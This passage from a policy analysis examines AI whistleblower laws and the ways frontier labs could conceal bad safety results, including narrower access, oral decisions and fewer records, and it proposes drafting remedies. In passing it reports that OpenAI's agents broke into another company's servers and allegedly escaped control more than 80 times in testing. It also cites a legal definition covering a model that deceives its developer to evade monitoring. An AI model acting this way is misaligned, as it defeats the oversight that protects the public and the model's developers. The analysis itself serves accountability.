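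An employee with a complaint can't rely on Apollo's team as a confidential channel, because OpenAI would probably learn who had approached the team. The overseers at Millstone had much more freedom, and they had a duty to pass on safety concerns that workers would not raise themselves.

OpenAI also influences what the assessors can publish. Apollo can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the company from gossip, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate account that Apollo can't prove another way. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where concealment is probably easiest. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already set out principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before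 publication. Such a delay is common when researchers find security flaws, and does little harm if it is short.

Several terms make concealment harder. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access that OpenAI refused. It will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so executives can't hide a bad result from the committee by redacting the public version. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it can't replace a regulator.

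The four organisations have different depths of access. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and takes no payment. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

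Outside access has still grown a good deal. OpenAI let outsiders test early versions of GPT-4 before its release. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of the assurances it had received. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. A lab that only wanted to hide its internal models would hardly have agreed to this. But OpenAI approved the people and topics in its pilot, and whistleblowers are most useful on topics a company wouldn't approve.

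### Safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI has also given itself something like a duty to record. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes written safety cases and a review that each model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If a safety case depends on monitoring software to catch a certain kind of attack, an engineer who finds that the software misses it can point to a specific false claim instead of arguing that the model feels unsafe. Investigators at Millstone used the plant's safety analysis report in the same way.

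The comparison with a nuclear plant is imperfect because OpenAI wrote its own record-keeping rules and can change them, while a plant operator can't drop the rules it follows. The people who write a safety case may also know that managers want the model released and choose evidence that supports releasing it. Transluce will see some of this documentation, which should make a careless safety case riskier for OpenAI. The company will have to continue the work without Wang, who helped lead it.

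OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers, which would have forced any lab to revise its procedures, so these reviews can be explained without whistleblower exposure. The reviews may reflect an honest attempt to prevent another accident, pressure from regulators, or both.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic competes with OpenAI for staff and has also been subject to California's whistleblower law since January 2026. The October 2024 version of its main safety policy let employees report breaches of the policy anonymously to a designated officer. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that in July 2024 Anthropic had publicly given up such terms in severance agreements. This was two months after the story about OpenAI's contracts,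 so that exposure may have helped to change Anthropic's terms.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up.

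This looks more like security than defensive secrecy, since Anthropic kept the evidence from its rivals but let METR see it and criticise the company in public. The redactions might also have spared Anthropic some embarrassment. Readers can't judge that themselves and have to trust METR.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than the October firings suggest. An Anthropic researcher who gave dire public warnings in September had resigned, so there was no dispute over a dismissal. But Congressman Greg Casar told both companies, in letters his office published, that their unwillingness to provide information about security incidents was "deeply concerning". Both companies also control what METR may publish from their private data.

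### Why the cause is hard to isolate

No available study isolates the effect of a whistleblower law on an AI lab. There are too few frontier labs for the kind of comparison the accounting researchers made. California's law also began to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, so comparing the two can't show what either would have done without the law.

Other events in 2026 also make the effect of whistleblower exposure hard to isolate. Within about a week of the October firings, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, California's attorney general had subpoenaed it, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety at both labs. These events gave OpenAI reasons to improve its testing and to be careful about what it put in writing, whether or not it expected an employee to talk.

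The absence of public complaints is also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no new public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic in the second half of 2025. Employees may have had fewer grievances or been less willing to voice them. Data on internal reports and on who can read safety results would help distinguish between these explanations, but the labs hold both, and neither appears in the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described.

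## California's SB 53 and other AI whistleblower laws: which kinds of concealment they make costly

SB 53 forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. It also requires large labs to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and lets California fine them for misleading the public about it. These duties make it harder for a lab to lie about a safety test or quietly skip one. But a lab can still legally limit who sees a bad result, or discuss it without taking notes.

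### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

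A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the rest of the act. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a loss of control. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, not to journalists or outside safety groups.

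SB 53 sets a high bar for reports of danger. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. The law would probably not help someone in her position, because such concerns seldom involve the kinds of catastrophe it lists.

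Violations are easier to report than catastrophic risks. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who sees the lab skip a promised check can report that without having to show that it could lead to fifty deaths. The requirement to comply also gives the lab a reason to promise little in its framework.

### The internal channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share concerns and responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any the employee accused. An executive would therefore have to break the law to hide a complaint from the board, and directors who have read it can hardly claim later that they did not know. Ganz and Koch recommend that the channel be independent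 of executives and lawyers, but the act does not require that independence or written updates.

In a retaliation lawsuit, the burden of proof is the same as under section 211 for nuclear workers. A court can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in deciding whether to do so. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), the act limits relief to injunctions and legal fees. However, its remedies are in addition to those in other California laws, so an employee who reported a violation could probably also claim damages under the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

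The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer misleads the public, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical incident or breaks its own framework. These penalties don't cover retaliation, and they are small. In the worked example, the lab stopped hiding the problem when the extra penalty was four times what it gained by releasing early. A $1 million fine reaches that ratio only if an early release is worth $250,000 or less.

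### Use and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the state government knows how many employees have used the law. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general's anonymised, aggregated annual summaries don't begin until 1 January 2027. The number of reports alone will be as hard to interpret as the number of allegations at Millstone.

The earliest public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside the labs, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", Nolan (2026) reported. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under SB 53 or lawsuit under its whistleblower section appears to have become public since.

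The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious, but SB 53 did not cover it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

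The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

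These are allegations, but they suggest how much SB 53 lets a lab keep private. A lab has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and most incidents in which nobody gets hurt do not qualify. An employee who knew about the undisclosed incidents could have gone to the attorney general, but to be sure of protection, the employee would have needed to believe that the incidents revealed either a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

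### Six ways to conceal a bad result

| Method | Effect of SB 53 | What a lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Leaves it free | Show the result to eight people instead of fifty |
| Fewer written records | Mostly leaves it free | Keep few notes behind its published summaries |
| Oral decisions | Leaves them free | Approve a release in a meeting without minutes |
| Legal review | Makes it costlier if a public statement becomes misleading | Let lawyers edit internal reports |
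| Studies not run | Makes this costlier once the lab has promised the study | Promise fewer studies |
| Silencing contracts | Forbids them for protected disclosures | Ban staff from talking to the press |

When a lab restricts access to information, the act protects only people who have already made a disclosure. A lab that stops showing test results to an engineer because she went to the attorney general is probably retaliating. If the lab cuts her off earlier because she seems likely to go, the protection doesn't apply, since she hasn't disclosed anything yet.

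SB 53 ties its record-keeping duties to what a lab publishes. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new model. It may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then explain the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. It doesn't have to keep the raw results, drafts and messages used to write the summary under this rule. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

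A lab must also describe how it reviews these assessments before it releases a model. It need not promise to keep minutes, but the commitments it does make are binding. If a lab's framework commits it to written safety cases like those OpenAI has described, dropping them would break the law unless the lab changed the framework, published the new version within 30 days and justified the change. Labs therefore take much less legal risk if they weaken their rules publicly than if they do so privately.

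The same applies to studies. SB 53 does not list the tests a lab must run, so a lab with a vague framework can choose not to run them. If the framework names a test and the lab skips it, an employee can report that. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, which might have exposed more obvious gaps, but amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

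Legal review is harder to judge. If a lawyer cuts a finding from an internal report and the lab publishes a summary without it, the summary may be materially misleading, which the act forbids. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a lab would no doubt cite its lawyer's advice as evidence of both. Section 1102.5 also lets employers act against staff who breach attorney-client privilege or disclose trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, which makes it much more useful in a lab, where almost everything is a trade secret.

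The clearest of these rules is SB 53's ban on contracts, including non-disparagement promises, that stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. It would not have stopped all of what OpenAI did in 2024, because a lab could still try to use a non-disparagement promise to stop public criticism.

### Fewer people with risk duties

Because SB 53 protects only staff who work on risk, a lab could reduce its exposure by giving that work to fewer people. Take the lab in the worked example, but suppose the law raises the chance of talking from 0.002 to 0.006 only among covered employees, who make up just ten of the fifty people informed. The chance of exposure is

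1 - (0.994^10 × 0.998^40) = 13.1%

That is half the 26.0% in the original example. The lab gains 6.9 if it tells all fifty people and still releases the model, compared with 4.2 if it hides the problem from forty of them. Because it doesn't have to hide the problem from anyone, it avoids most of the losses from concealment.

Some things reduce this incentive in practice. Employees outside the definition are still protected by section 1102.5 when they report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. If that raised their chance of talking to 0.004, the release would gain the lab only 0.2. The definition also depends on what an employee is responsible for, so a court may look at the work itself rather than the job title. A lab that publishes a framework describing how it manages risk would also find it awkward to claim that almost none of its employees are responsible for managing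 that risk.

The gap remains for dangers that break no law. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice that one can design a pathogen may have no protection under either statute. The lab could also send its risk work to contractors, whom SB 53 does not mention. I expect labs would make such choices mainly for ordinary staffing reasons, but the choices would still leave them less exposed to whistleblowing.

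### The federal bill, New York and the EU

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who can report what | Duty to record or retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Risk staff: catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Employees: substantial and specific dangers, violations of law and security weaknesses | None |
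| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | No whistleblower section, but a general state law covers dangers | Close to SB 53 after amendments |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Both apply to general-purpose models | Workers, contractors and former staff: breaches of the AI Act | Technical documentation, with a copy kept for ten years |

The federal bill would protect more employees than SB 53 and set a lower threshold of danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill would also make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment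 to the annual defence bill.

The bill would remove the incentive to give risk duties to fewer people, but leave the incentive to give fewer people the results.

Congress could also weaken the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If a federal law replaced SB 53's publication requirements with only a ban on retaliation, employees would have fewer written promises to check a lab's conduct against.

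The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 went much further on records. It required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in return for amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and appear to have removed the recordkeeping duty. New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law forbids it.

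The EU's rules make concealment the most costly. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models, and show regulators the documentation on request. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative who keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market. Developers of the most capable models must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, so a lab that avoids looking for a danger may be breaking the law. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $5 billion in revenue, that is $150 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation.

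The EU's AI Office also runs a whistleblowing channel. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against a Californian employer. Outsiders know least about the models that a lab uses only internally, and these may fall outside the documentation duties too.

### Destroying evidence and impeding reports

General US law can punish people and companies for destroying a test report that investigators or litigants may want to see. Under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, anyone who destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal matter faces up to 20 years in prison. The section can apply before an investigation opens, if the person acts in contemplation of one. It does not cover purely state investigations, but California has its own misdemeanour offence of destroying evidence. In civil cases, federal courts can impose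 severe sanctions on a party that deletes electronic evidence to deprive its opponent of it.

These rules protect existing records, but they do not require a lab to write anything down, and they allow routine deletion. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2005, it noted that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid document retention policy, even though such policies partly serve to keep information from others. A lab that deletes all chats after 30 days, and adopted that policy before it expected any dispute, is therefore fairly safe until it has a duty to preserve them. Under these rules, destroying records late is legally riskier than never creating them.

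The SEC's rule against impeding reports has a similar limit. It forbids any action that hinders someone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies; in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. The rule could cover reports that a lab misled investors about its safety tests, but it might not cover reports that a lab was reckless with the public if the lab had been candid with investors. A lab also doesn't impede a report, in the usual sense, when it keeps an employee from learning there is anything to report.

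### Drafting remedies

Ganz and Koch want laws to protect both oral and written disclosures. SB 53 does not distinguish between the two, so it probably covers both already, but saying so explicitly would be an easy change and would help staff whose managers avoid written discussion. Oral disclosures are harder to prove, because two people may remember a conversation differently, and an employee could later describe a passing remark as a warning. A reporting channel that keeps a written record of each oral report, confirmed by the employee, would solve much of this.

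Ganz and Koch also want to protect "duty speech", the disclosures employees make as part of their normal work. This matters particularly under SB 53, because the employees it covers are people whose job is to talk about risk. A lab could argue that a researcher who reported a dangerous result was only doing that job, and so was not protected. Section 1102.5 rules out this argument for reports of violations, but SB 53's own section does not. The objection is that every routine test report would be protected, so a lab that dismissed a safety researcher for poor work might have to defend the decision in court. That could make labs more reluctant to hire safety staff, although they already accept a similar risk with other employees who report violations.

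Extending protection to contractors and outside evaluators would stop a lab from reducing its exposure to whistleblowing by outsourcing risk work. It would also legally protect more people who take sensitive information out of the company. Limiting their protected disclosures to government bodies and the lab itself, as the federal bill does for employees, would address most of this security concern, provided the government bodies can keep secrets.

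Few proposals directly address narrower access. Ganz and Koch would protect people whom the employer perceives as likely to become whistleblowers. This would cover an engineer who loses access before she complains. Labs would then have to defend some ordinary security decisions, and an employee who doesn't need the material might sue to regain access. Lawmakers could instead require each framework to name the roles that must see every catastrophic risk result. Withholding a result from someone in such a role would be a violation that any colleague could report. A lab might fill those roles with loyal people, but it could no longer justify hiding a result from its safety staff as compartmentalisation.

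Requiring labs to keep records would be the most effective way to counter oral decisions and missing tests. A lab would have to log each required test, its result and the person who accepted the risk, as nuclear plants do. The log would take staff time and would be valuable to thieves, since it would list the most dangerous things each model can do. The lab could keep it offline and let inspectors read it on site.

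A more serious objection is that record-keeping may become a formality. Staff may fill in the log to satisfy an inspector and hold the real discussion elsewhere, as some Google employees apparently did on WhatsApp. They would have less reason to do so if they had to record results and decisions but not every early opinion. Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the tests to check the log.

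Penalties for concealment work only if a lab can't easily pass off secrecy as security, as the lab in the worked example did. Ganz and Koch recommend fines proportional to revenue for companies that retaliate, and criminal penalties for the managers responsible. Lawmakers could apply the same scale to a lab that falsifies a required record or withholds a result from someone entitled to it. A broader offence of "concealing risk" would cover conduct that is hard to tell apart from legitimate security, and might frighten managers into writing down even less.

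None of the four laws in the table pays whistleblowers a share of the fines. Under SB 53, such rewards would probably be too small either to encourage many reports or to make managers more secretive. The SEC's top rate of 30% would yield at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine. Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch. Guaranteeing that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation recover their lost equity could therefore matter more than a reward. So could letting foreign employees stay in the country while they contest a dismissal, because they can lose their visa along with the job. Both measures would make staff more willing to talk, which would still give a lab some reason to share information with fewer of them.
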